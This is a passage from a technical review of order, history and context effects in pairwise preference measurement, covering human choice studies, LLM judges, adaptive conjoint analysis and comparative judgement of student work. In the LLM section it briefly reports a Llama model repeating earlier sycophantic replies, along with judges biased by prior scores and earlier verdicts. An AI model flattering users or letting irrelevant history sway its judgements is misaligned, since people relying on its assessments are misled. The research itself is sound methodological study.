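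Banavar and Bornstein, in *Independent, not irrelevant*, argue that trial order matters. In one of their data sets, 56 people chose the lottery with the higher expected value 71% of the time when the gap in expected value was larger than on the previous trial, and 64% when it was smaller. In another, 98 people chose a gamble over a sure amount 50% of the time when the gap was larger than on the previous trial, and 47% when it was smaller. But a gap that is larger than the previous one is also likely to be large, and people find choices with large gaps easier. If gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and came in random order, those larger than the previous gap would average two thirds and those smaller would average one third. The raw percentages would therefore differ even if people forgot every trial immediately.

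Their statistical models do account for the current pair. Models fitted to choices alone showed reliable order effects for 7% of people in the first data set and for no one in the other two, though this does not show that effects were absent. Models that also used response times showed order effects for nearly everyone in a task about immediate and delayed rewards, and for most people in the task with gambles and sure amounts. The previous trial may therefore affect how quickly people decide more than what they choose.

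### Why lotteries may be a special case

The null results come from options that leave little to interpret. A lottery's description lists every prize and its probability, so a person can work out her answer anew each time. According to self-perception theory, people whose preferences are vague infer them from their own behaviour, much as they would infer a stranger's. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who can't remember whether she likes a shampoo but remembers buying it, and concludes that she must like it. Someone looking at two stated sums and their odds needs such evidence less. Arad's students, by contrast, had to decide how much a candidate's income, health or warmth should count, and once they had decided, they may have kept the same answer.

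The studies also differ in payment. All three groups of lottery researchers told participants that they would play one randomly selected choice for money. This gives people a reason to treat each pair as if it were the only one, and no reason to balance a risky choice with a safe one. Arad's choices were hypothetical, so participants lost no money by being consistent. Users in a preference search typically aren't paid for single answers, and their final outcome depends on all their answers together.

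The first choices also differed in difficulty. Alós-Ferrer and Granic's participants began with choices that had an obviously correct answer, so they gave up nothing they might regret. If people raise their opinion of an option to justify a hard trade-off, that experiment could not have shown it. The experiments by Wilcox and by Spicer and colleagues did include trade-offs, but they tested how other pairs influence a choice and did not isolate the effect of having chosen a particular lottery before.

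The lottery studies differ from Arad's in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters. Alós-Ferrer and Granic's design could help if researchers applied it to less clearly defined options. With computers, half of the buyers would first compare x with a plainly worse machine, and the other half would compare it with a plainly better one. All of them would then choose between x and y. The experiment would be harder to run with exoskeleton gaits or rendered images, because the experimenter would need a gait or an image that everyone agrees is worse.

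## Language models that judge many pairs in one conversation

A language model's history is much easier to control than a person's. A buyer who has compared 20 computers can't forget them on request, so experimenters can only balance people's histories against each other. A language model computes each answer from the text in its context window, which holds its instructions, any earlier queries and answers, and the current query. As *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model itself stores nothing between calls. Chat products seem continuous because they resend the earlier conversation with each new message or use a separate memory module.

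*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with a guessing game. The researchers told models to "think of" a number from 1 to 10 without writing it down, then asked whether it was a particular number. A model that had settled on a number would answer yes to exactly one of the ten possible questions. Most of the 17 models nearly always answered no, regardless of the number. An earlier answer can therefore affect a later one only if it is in the text.

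Starting a new conversation for each query empties the history h and sets c to zero. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) did this when it asked GPT to choose between options such as 1,000 tokens in one month and 1,004 in two months. But putting many judgments in one conversation is cheaper, and a preference search inside a chat would put them together automatically.

### The effect of seeing an earlier answer

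Researchers can remove a model's earlier answers from the conversation, which allows experiments that are impossible with people. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked the model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt let it change its answer, sometimes after advice attributed to another model. The researchers either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice.

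This design avoids the problem that Chen and Risen found in free-choice experiments, because the first answer is equally informative about the model's inclinations in both conditions. A search that repeated a query with the earlier answer still visible could therefore count the same evidence twice.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested whether a model's answer to one question affects its answer to another. The study used 22 open-weight models and yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer, then asked a different question about the same subject, so the two conversations differed only in that word. Switching the first answer changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the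 other, which was one of the smallest models.

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for more than half of the question pairs. This may reflect the meaning of the questions rather than contrast, because someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The direction of the effect can also change with the prompt, as it can for position bias. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first "Yes" raised the chance of a second for 12% of pairs when the system prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent, and for 81% when it told the model to be a helpful assistant. The meaning of the questions can't explain this difference.

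A real effect can also be invisible in a model's answers if the model almost always gives the same answer. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) asked the same Qwen model pairs of questions in both orders, keeping its first answer in the conversation. Its answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of 18 pairs in the main version. If a model says yes 99.9% of the time, a shift of one logit against "yes" lowers this only to 99.7%. The same shift would lower 50% to 27%.

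Longer answers may affect later judgments more strongly. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin more favourably after writing an essay in his favour and less favourably after writing one against him. Both shifts were larger when the prompt nominally let the model choose which essay to write. This resembles choice-induced preference change, but a conversation containing an essay full of arguments is very different from one containing a list of "A" or "B" answers.

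### The accumulated message effect

A larger experiment in 2026 tested whether a run of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts biases the next verdict. Its author calls this bias the accumulated message effect. The experiment used 84,088 calls to 12 models from five providers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models judged single items, not pairs, and gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether some code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 items appeared alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly positive, mostly negative or evenly mixed.

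The average bias score was −0.054, or about five percentage points, and the standardised effect was −0.17. History changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of model, item and history combinations.

The direction of the effect is harder to establish, because the study's conclusion that models shift towards the prevailing verdict conflicts with its definition of the score. It defines the score as the change in the probability of whichever verdict prevails in the history. The average was −0.113 after mostly negative histories and +0.053 after mostly positive ones. By that definition, "no" became 11 percentage points less likely after mostly negative histories and "yes" became 5 points more likely after mostly positive ones, so the models became more lenient in both cases. The study's conclusion would follow only if the score were the change in the probability of "yes".

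Other results in the study support the stated definition. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time when it saw them alone, and accepted them every time after a mostly negative history. The study scores these cases as −1, but they would score +1 if the score were the change in the probability of "yes". The probabilities of individual tokens also support the definition. For code, both kinds of history raised the probability of "yes" from 13% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 14% for Llama 3.2 3B.

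The data therefore suggest that both positive and negative earlier verdicts made models more lenient, and that negative ones had the larger effect. The difference between the two, about six points, is a contrast effect, but this estimate is rough because the two averages cover somewhat different sets of items. The overall figure of five points is even harder to interpret because it averages changes in "no" with changes in "yes".

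Responses that the software couldn't classify as yes or no add uncertainty. They made up 7.1% of all responses, and 9.7% when there was no history. Depending on how they are classified, the average effect could be anywhere from −0.025 to −0.32 standard deviations. Neither extreme is likely, but the true average could be considerably smaller than the reported one.

The standardised effect was −0.36 for items on which a model's verdicts had varied most without any history, and −0.15 for items on which they had been unanimous. This difference could arise even if history shifted the logits equally for both groups, because the same shift barely moves a probability close to 0% or 100%, as with Kang's near-certain answers.

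The average effect was no larger after 50 verdicts than after 5. The experiment included no shorter histories, so a single verdict might be enough to produce the effect. This pattern may not hold in every case, because Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" for code rose by a further 4 to 13 points between 5 and 50 verdicts.

A follow-up placed five negative verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation with 45 balanced ones. The average score for two models was between −0.36 and −0.39 in every case. The study takes this as evidence that position doesn't matter. But with entirely balanced histories, the same models scored −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, an average of about −0.38. The five negative verdicts may therefore have had no effect on the scores, in which case their position couldn't have mattered.

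Replacing the balanced verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers reduced the scores to −0.05 and −0.18, so most of the effect seems to come from having judged other items, and relatively little from the length of the conversation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found a similar leniency when a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, judged several criteria together instead of separately. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

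### Contrast between successive verdicts

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) measured the effect of each verdict on the next. Three models each judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, accepting or rejecting every proposal within one shared context. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar patterns.

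Up to half of this gap could arise even if history had no effect. If a judge always accepted the same 20 proposals and rejected the other 10, it would accept 20 of the remaining 29 after a rejection but only 19 after an acceptance, a difference of 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points. The observed gap is 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9), so some contrast probably remains, but it may be only about 3 points, or 0.15 logits.

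The cause could be the previous verdict or the previous proposal, since rejected proposals tend to be worse. Armstrong's method of inserting the answer would separate the two. Other kinds of behaviour show assimilation instead. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), which held the current question fixed, a Llama 3.1 model tended to repeat earlier refusals and sycophantic replies but was much less prone to repeat hallucinations.

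### Judges that see a prior score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used a prior score as the history. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. The prompt contained either no background information, a note that the text was a revision, or that note plus an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from below the pass mark but presented it as genuine. The table compares prompts that had a prior score with prompts that had no background information.

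| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The decline in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, but the value of the prior score may not have caused it. On one creative text, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no background information, 4.80 with the revision note, and 4.36 with both the note and a prior score. Whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. If anchoring were the cause, a lower prior score should have pulled the new score down further, so the model may have been responding to the information that an earlier version had failed.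 A judge that doesn't know the scores are random could reasonably treat that as evidence. On another text, though, each additional point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.27.

The researchers tried two remedies on that second text, where the prior score lowered the average by 0.43. Asking the model for a step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. When they told it to ignore prior scores, the drop was 0.46, although the size of the prior score no longer mattered.

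The warning worked better for categories than for scores. GPT-4.1 sorted company messages into three classes and sometimes saw a wrong label attributed to an earlier evaluation. For 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, the wrong label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. Choosing a category is closer to a pairwise query than giving a score is, but all of these judgments concerned single items.

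### Deployment context and pairwise preferences

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) studied pairwise choices in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, but they varied the task each query was part of, rather than the queries that came before it. Five models made over 1.2 million choices, either with no stated task or while reasoning about what to put in a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The researchers showed each pair in both orders.

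In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes". For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of tests. Paraphrasing the prompt did so in 10%. Changing the temperature, which controls randomness, did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce.

In the other experiment, the researchers fitted a separate Thurstone utility function for each task to choices among 50 outcomes, many of them from Mazeika and colleagues' study. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but for only two regions when it was a video script and for none with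 the other tasks.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates, the ratios of one outcome's utility to another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. This probably overstates the effect of context, because the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates would differ even if the true rate never changed. Ratios are also unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. The average difference between two tasks was smaller, a factor of 1.55 for the median pair.

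A model can still have a stable utility within each task, because a task that stays the same throughout a search changes u but not c. But these results show that an empty history doesn't reveal a context-free preference. All five models ranked countries in the Global North higher with no stated task than they did on average across the five conditions.

### From single verdicts to successive pairs

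No published experiment appears to vary the earlier preference pairs in a conversation and measure a model's choice in a later one. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the same factual pair, and most of the other studies used single items. Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities stayed stable when unrelated text came before each query, but unrelated text probably affects choices less than most other kinds of conversation history.

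The single-item results may not apply to pairs. If earlier verdicts make a model more lenient towards everything, both options benefit and the effect cancels out, just as drift in a person's rating scale does. But earlier verdicts could still affect the choice if the model tends to repeat the letter "A", changes how much weight it gives to memory and price, or prefers an option it has already chosen.

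These effects would be easy to separate in a language model because an experimenter could erase and replace the conversation history. The experimenter could show the model several pairs of computers, insert its answers, and then ask about x and y in both orders. Changing only the inserted answers would measure carry-over, and changing only the earlier prices would measure background contrast. Swapping the positions in the earlier pairs while keeping the same winners would show whether the model was repeating a letter or a preference. Each run would start from an identical model with no memory of the others, so the experimenter could test the same pair after thousands of different histories.

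## Statistical bias from adaptive selection alone

Adaptive selection can distort estimated utilities even if every answer reflects fixed utilities plus independent noise. Chance errors in early answers influence which pairs come next, so the later pairs are not a neutral sample. A researcher who compares an adaptive search with a fixed list of pairs may find different utilities and wrongly conclude that the questions changed people's preferences. Chen and Risen make the same kind of objection to free-choice experiments.

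### An example with two features

Market researchers use conjoint analysis to estimate how much each feature adds to the value of a product. In a popular adaptive version, people see two products and rate how much they prefer one to the other. The program then picks the next pair so that its estimates of the two products' utilities are as close as possible. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) showed that this rule biases the results.

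Their simplest case has two features. Suppose a better screen is worth $60 to the buyer and a fingerprint reader $40, and each of her answers contains a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20. The program first asks her to compare a computer that has the screen with one that has the reader. It then asks separately about whichever feature now looks less valuable and uses the first answer to work out the value of the other.

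When the reader looks less valuable, as it usually does, the program measures it directly, without bias, and adds the first answer to get the value of the screen. The reader looks less valuable only if the error in the first answer is above −$20. Such errors are positive on average, so the estimate of the screen's value is too high. When the error is below −$20, the screen looks less valuable. The program then measures the screen directly and subtracts the first answer, which is much too low, so the estimate of the reader's value is too high.

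With normally distributed errors, each feature gains $4.84 on average over all cases, which is 8% for the screen and 12% for the reader. The proof in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* implies that the two features gain the same amount whatever the shape of the error distribution, so the less valuable feature always gains proportionally more.

### The winner's curse

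With more features, the program has many candidate pairs and picks the one with the smallest predicted gap. Some pairs have a small predicted gap because the options really are close, and others because earlier errors made them look close. The buyer's answer therefore tends to show a larger gap than the program predicted, and on balance the program raises its estimates of the weights. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder often overestimated the prize the most.

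Hauser and Toubia tested this explanation on simulated people whose true weights for ten features were between 0 and 100. The estimated weights had an overall bias of 4.21 when the program balanced the pairs and 0.11 when it did not. They then kept the same balanced pairs but redrew the random errors in the answers, so the pairs no longer depended on the errors in the answers used for estimation. The bias fell to 0.20, which was not significantly different from zero.

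The bias also grew over roughly the first 20 questions before levelling off. Hauser and Toubia warn that this could make people's weights falsely appear to change during the session. Someone looking for carry-over between answers could easily make that mistake.

### The field comparison

The paper also reanalyses an experiment on laptop bags with nine optional features and two possible prices. Researchers randomly assigned 88 people to a fixed set of pairs and 80 to pairs that the adaptive program chose. Using 16 answers from each person, Hauser and Toubia report that the adaptive group's weights were 42% larger on average. The estimated value of a handle was about $28 in the adaptive group and $16 in the fixed group, so a company that could add one for $20 would do so based on the first estimate but not the second.

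The winner's curse probably explains only part of this difference. It raised weights by about 12% to 18% in the simulations, and three of the ten weights in the experiment were smaller in the adaptive group. More than a third of the total increase came from one feature, the size of the bag. Green, Krieger and Agarwal suggested another cause in 1991, that people stretch their answers to use the whole response scale. That would be a real context effect, because people who saw only closely matched pairs would exaggerate small gaps. Like the winner's curse, it would tend to raise the weights, so the experiment can't separate the two.

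The direction of the bias also depends on how the analyst combines people's answers. The 42% figure comes from fitting each person's answers separately and then averaging. When Hauser and Toubia fitted a single set of weights to everyone's answers, the adaptive group's weights were 53% smaller than the fixed group's. When someone cares a lot about a feature, the program offsets it with other features they like, so the pooled data contain many pairs in which that feature seems to make little difference. In a simulation where people's tastes varied, the pooled weights were 41% too low. Redrawing the tastes while keeping the same questions removed this bias, but redrawing the errors did not.

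All these results concern graded answers. Hauser and Toubia also tested one adaptive method that uses choices and found no significant bias relative to fixed questions, although that method selects pairs differently.

### Why the selection rule drops out of the likelihood

In *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) accepted that the bias exists but argued that analysts can ignore it once they have the data. They summarized the argument at a conference whose proceedings were published by Sawtooth Software (2008), which sells the adaptive program.

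The example has two features with true weights of 1 and 2, and errors with a standard deviation of 5. The first two questions measure the features separately. If both answers have the same sign, the third question sets one feature against the other. Otherwise, it combines them. The estimates averaged 1.198 and 2.406, so both were about 20% too high.

The argument for ignoring this concerns the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible utility function. Write q₁, q₂ and so on for the pairs, a₁, a₂ and so on for the answers, and hₜ for the history before query t. The rules of probability give

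P(all pairs and answers | u) = P(q₁ | u) × P(a₁ | q₁, u) × P(q₂ | h₂, u) × P(a₂ | q₂, h₂, u) × …

Half of these terms describe how the program selects pairs, and the other half describe how the buyer answers. The program selects each pair using only the history, so once the history is given, u makes no difference and P(qₜ | hₜ, u) is just P(qₜ | hₜ). If the program follows a fixed rule, this probability is 1. The standard model also says that history doesn't affect answers, so P(aₜ | qₜ, hₜ, u) is just P(aₜ | qₜ, u). The likelihood becomes

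[P(q₁) × P(q₂ | h₂) × …] × [P(a₁ | q₁, u) × P(a₂ | q₂, u) × …].

The first bracket is the same for every utility function, so the analyst can drop it without changing which function fits best or the relative probabilities of different functions. The second bracket is the product that Brochu and colleagues use to update their prior. In the running example, after the buyer picks x over y, the program asks about y and z whichever utility function she has. Both functions get a factor of 1 for that selection, so the 83% probability of the $25 function after her second answer is correct.

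An estimate can be biased even when the selection rule doesn't change how it is calculated. Suppose a program keeps asking a buyer to choose between x and y until she first picks x. The best-fitting probability is the share of answers in which she picked x, as it would be if the number of queries had been fixed in advance. If she really picks x 60% of the time, this share averages 77% over many repetitions, because the program always stops on a choice of x. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) uses the same kind of stopping rule to explain the problem. With many identical buyers, the bias disappears if the analyst divides the total number of choices of x by the total number of queries, which gives a value close to 60%.

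Liu and colleagues' argument is convincing for a program that must recommend a computer from one buyer's answers. It doesn't help a researcher who compares the average estimate from an adaptive group with the average from a control group. The bias is a property of such averages, so the two averages can differ even if the groups have the same preferences.

### Three conditions

The derivation requires the analyst to use every answer that influenced a later pair. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument from graded answers to choices and simulated what happens when some answers are left out. Each of 10,000 simulated travellers chose 16 times among three transport plans and buying none. The first two menus were random, and later ones showed the plans that best fitted the traveller's estimated tastes. The travellers valued access to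 public transport at $100 a month on average. The estimate was $96 from the first three menus and $191 from the third menu alone. By the 16th menu, the estimate was close to $100 with or without the first two menus, but some other estimates were still wrong when those two were left out.

In the running example, suppose the program always compares the incumbent with z, and the analyst has lost the buyer's first answer. The second query is x against z only if she picked x the first time, which has a probability of 60% under the $25 function and 40% under the $12.50 function. The selection term therefore depends on u and no longer drops out. An analyst who ignores it and starts from even odds treats buyers whom the program has already sorted as if they were a random sample.

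Danaf and colleagues say that Hauser and Toubia's simulated estimates were biased after they left out people's initial ratings of the features. Leaving out data can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' example uses all three answers and still has a bias of 20%.

Selection must also depend only on recorded data, although a random element in the program does no harm because its probabilities don't depend on the buyer's utility. But if a sales assistant picks the next pair by watching the buyer's face, the choice of pair contains information about u that the model leaves out. Danaf and colleagues give the example of a travel survey that shows car options only to people who have said they are willing to buy a car. If the analyst leaves out that answer, the estimates may be wrong.

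The remaining condition is that history does not affect answers. If it fails, the selection terms still drop out, because the program still chooses pairs using only recorded data. The mistake comes in the next step, when the analyst replaces P(aₜ | qₜ, hₜ, u) with P(aₜ | qₜ, u), which leaves c out of the general equation. Suppose choosing x has made x more attractive by 0.3 logits, and the buyer now picks x over z. The standard model puts the probability of the $25 function at 40%, but it should be 43%. An analyst who included the right c could still ignore the selection rule. Similarly, Danaf and colleagues say their argument can cover preferences that change over time only if the model describes the change.

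This result therefore doesn't show that adaptive selection is harmless when context effects exist. Selection may also change people's answers by changing the histories they see.

### Inflated reliability in school assessment

Comparative judgement is a way of marking student work. Judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a scale of quality. In adaptive comparative judgement, the program pairs pieces that seem similar in quality, because an easy comparison provides little information.

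A team at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed the adaptive version. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 judges compared about 350 design portfolios. After four rounds that matched portfolios with similar numbers of wins, the program chose pairs about 0.67 logits apart, so that the better portfolio should win two times in three. The judges saw less than 6% of the possible pairs, yet the reported reliability was 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

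Reliability here means the proportion of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences. The program calculates it as 1 − (e/s)², where e is the typical error of an estimate and s is the standard deviation of all the estimates. In the portfolio trial, s was 4.45 times e, which gives a reliability of 0.95. Anything that exaggerates s therefore raises the reported reliability, even if the ranking is no more accurate.

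Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive judging and obtained reliabilities above 0.8 from random data, which contain no real differences. If every judge tosses a coin, essays that win their first few tosses are then paired with each other. One of each pair has to win again, and its estimate rises further because its opponent was also rated highly. Early losers are also paired with each other, and the one that loses again falls further, so the estimates spread out at both ends. If the pairs were random, a lucky essay would mostly beat average ones, and its estimate would rise less.

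Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same inflation with real judges. Examiners compared 150 English essays from the exams that pupils in England take at 16. One group judged adaptively chosen pairs and another judged random pairs. The adaptive group also compared nearly all possible pairs among 20 of the essays, which showed how far apart those essays really were.

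The reliability reported in the final analysis was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random ones. Correcting the exaggerated spread reduced the adaptive figure to 0.84, so about half of the apparent advantage was inflation. The rest may be a real gain from better pairing, but the adaptive group also made slightly more comparisons per essay, and its examiners may have agreed more with each other. The scale from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with a senior examiner's marks, so there is no sign that the adaptive scale was more valid.

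The company that ran the software had found a similar problem. When two sets of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays, the reported reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. According to Kimbell, two of the company's researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, confirmed in simulations that adaptive pairing inflated reliability, especially in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. In 2018 they recommended pairing pieces at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, and not trusting the reliability figure before 15 rounds with a 1.5-logit gap or 12 rounds with a 2.5-logit gap. The software's new owner has adopted these recommendations.

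This remedy gives up much of the benefit of adaptive pairing. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better piece wins. A comparison yields about 90% of the maximum information at a gap of 0.67 logits, 60% at 1.5, and 28% at 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds would remove the inflation, but he also asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile when random pairs give a secure result with a few more rounds.

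### Better estimates from adaptive pairs

Hamilton and Tawn address the problem by changing the estimation instead of the pairing. They show that the selection terms drop out for the Bradley–Terry model too, so the same answers always give the same estimates. But adaptive pairing makes extreme sets of answers more likely.

Analysts usually add a penalty to keep the estimates from becoming too extreme. The most common one in this field depends on each essay's share of wins. It works poorly with adaptive pairs because the program matches essays with similar opponents. Even an excellent essay may then win only a little more than half of its comparisons, so the penalty barely affects it. Hamilton and Tawn recommend a penalty that acts as if each essay had also won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other essay. An essay with an extreme estimate then receives a large penalty,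 whatever its actual share of wins.

The table shows the standard deviation of estimated quality, in logits, for different methods applied to the English essays. The last column combines the adaptive, random and all-pairs data.

| Method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | Not available | 1.52 |
| Usual penalty, based on share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
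| Extra comparisons with every essay, weight 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Extra comparisons with every essay, weight 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, the adaptive data imply that examiners would prefer the better of two essays one standard deviation apart 99% of the time. The combined data imply 82%. The recommended penalty brings the estimates from the same adaptive answers close to those from the combined data, so the difference in spread is not evidence of a context effect, such as close comparisons making the examiners much more sensitive to quality.

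The right penalty strength depends on how adaptive the pairing is. A weight of 0.5 suits the adaptively paired essays but seems to shrink the estimates from random pairs too much. In simulations with 100 items and 20 rounds, a weight of 0.3 was enough for a simpler adaptive scheme that matched items by number of wins, while the usual penalty still left substantial bias.

Hamilton and Tawn also propose a bootstrap correction, which uses simulated data to estimate the bias and then subtracts it. In their simulations, it removed most of the bias for every quality distribution and pairing scheme they tried. They couldn't apply it to the English essays because the details of the pairing program were not available. A researcher who has those details can also check for context effects by simulating answers from a fixed utility, running them through the same program, and measuring how large a difference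 adaptive selection produces on its own.

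## How adaptive selection strengthens context effects

Adaptive selection causes the winner's curse and similar biases even when context doesn't affect anyone's answers. When context does affect answers, adaptive selection also matters because it determines which pairs and histories the chooser sees. The usual selection rules produce closely matched pairs, show the same incumbent repeatedly, and offer options that grow more alike as the search narrows. All of these can make context effects larger or harder to detect.

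### Closely matched pairs

Toubia, Hauser and Simester, in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, recommend choice balance, which means asking questions to which every answer is about equally likely, given the earlier answers. Their program tracks all the feature weights that fit the answers so far and looks for a question that cuts this set in half. If all the weights in the set are equally plausible, an even cut leaves 50% of it. An 80–20 cut leaves 68% on average, because the answer usually points to the larger part.

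An even forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer is indifferent. Before the first answer in the running example, the program gives z a 50% chance of beating y, but only because it doesn't know which utility function she has. Under either function her preference is a fairly strong 1.2 logits. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) choose queries by their expected information, which separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

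information = H(answer) − average of H(answer given u).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is largest when the program considers both answers equally likely, and the second is smallest when the buyer would answer reliably. A question about y and z provides 0.22 bits of information on average, while one about x and y provides only 0.03. A question about two identical computers would provide none, although the program would also consider both answers equally likely.

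As the search continues, the program's forecasts improve, and a 50-50 forecast increasingly means that the buyer really is close to indifferent. Suppose the program offers 16 extra gigabytes at its current estimate of what she would pay. Her utility gap is 0.64 if the estimate is wrong by $10 a gigabyte, and 0.13 if it is wrong by $2.

Context changes more answers when the gap between two options is small. If the options are equal, a context effect of 0.5 logits raises the probability of choosing the favoured one from 50% to 62%. If one option is better by 2 logits, the same effect in its favour raises its probability from 88% to 92%, and if it is better by 3 logits, from 95% to 97%, a change of less than 2 points. An effect against the better option lowers its probability by slightly more, about 6 and 3 points respectively. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which is also the formula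 for the information in a comparison, so context has the largest effect on the comparisons that are most informative about the gap.

A larger change in the answers doesn't always mean a larger error in the fitted utility, though. Suppose every pair differs by 16 gigabytes, the program knows the buyer's sensitivity to price, and context always pushes her 0.5 logits towards more memory. She then answers as if she valued a gigabyte at about $7.80 more. With enough answers, the program would estimate $33 per gigabyte instead of $25, whether or not the pairs were close. Close pairs do more damage when the program acts on a few answers, or when its choice of pairs changes the push.

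Background contrast can work in this second way. Suppose the first pair prices memory at $40 a gigabyte, and every later pair uses the price at which the buyer is currently indifferent. With the averaging formula and k at 0.5, the first pair raises that price from $25, her own rate, to $32.50. The second pair uses $32.50, which becomes part of the background for the third. After 20 pairs, the average price she has seen is still $3.76 above her own rate. If pairs 2 to 20 had all used $25, the average would be only $0.75 above it. Adaptive selection has made the first pair's influence five times as large. That influence still fades, because each new price is closer to her own rate than the average before it.

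### A repeated incumbent

Many searches, including the one by Brochu and colleagues, compare each new option with the current best one. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) used a version of preferential Bayesian optimization that always includes the current best option in the comparison.

If the incumbent always comes first and γ is 0.5, an equally good challenger wins only 38% of the time, and a challenger must be better by 0.5 to win half the time. The incumbent has a 9% chance of beating five equally good challengers in a row, compared with 3% without position bias. Because each new incumbent takes over the favoured position, the search tends to keep an early winner too long. A negative γ makes the program replace good incumbents too readily.

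The program can detect this order bias only if it compares losing options again. Suppose it compares x with y, y with z, and z with x, always showing the first-named option first. Adding the three logits cancels the utilities and leaves 3γ, three times the effect of being shown first. A program that discards losing options can't make all three comparisons.

Carry-over can add to the incumbent's advantage. If choosing an option makes it more attractive by 0.3 logits, an incumbent that has won once and always comes first has a total advantage of 0.8 logits. The evidence that choosing an option makes it more attractive is mixed, but this effect has the most opportunities to occur in a search that repeats the incumbent.

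A related design compares each new option with the one just before it. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) develops this design for products that are expensive to make and can't be stored, such as plant-based meat that operators must judge while it is warm. The paper states that its model leaves out order and carry-over effects. If an operator favours the newer sample by 0.2 logits, each sample appears 0.2 logits better relative to the previous one than it really is, which adds up to 4 logits of apparent improvement over 20 comparisons. The Gaussian process limits this error because it gives each combination of machine settings a single utility for the whole search, but this helps only if the search returns to similar settings.

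### Options that grow more alike

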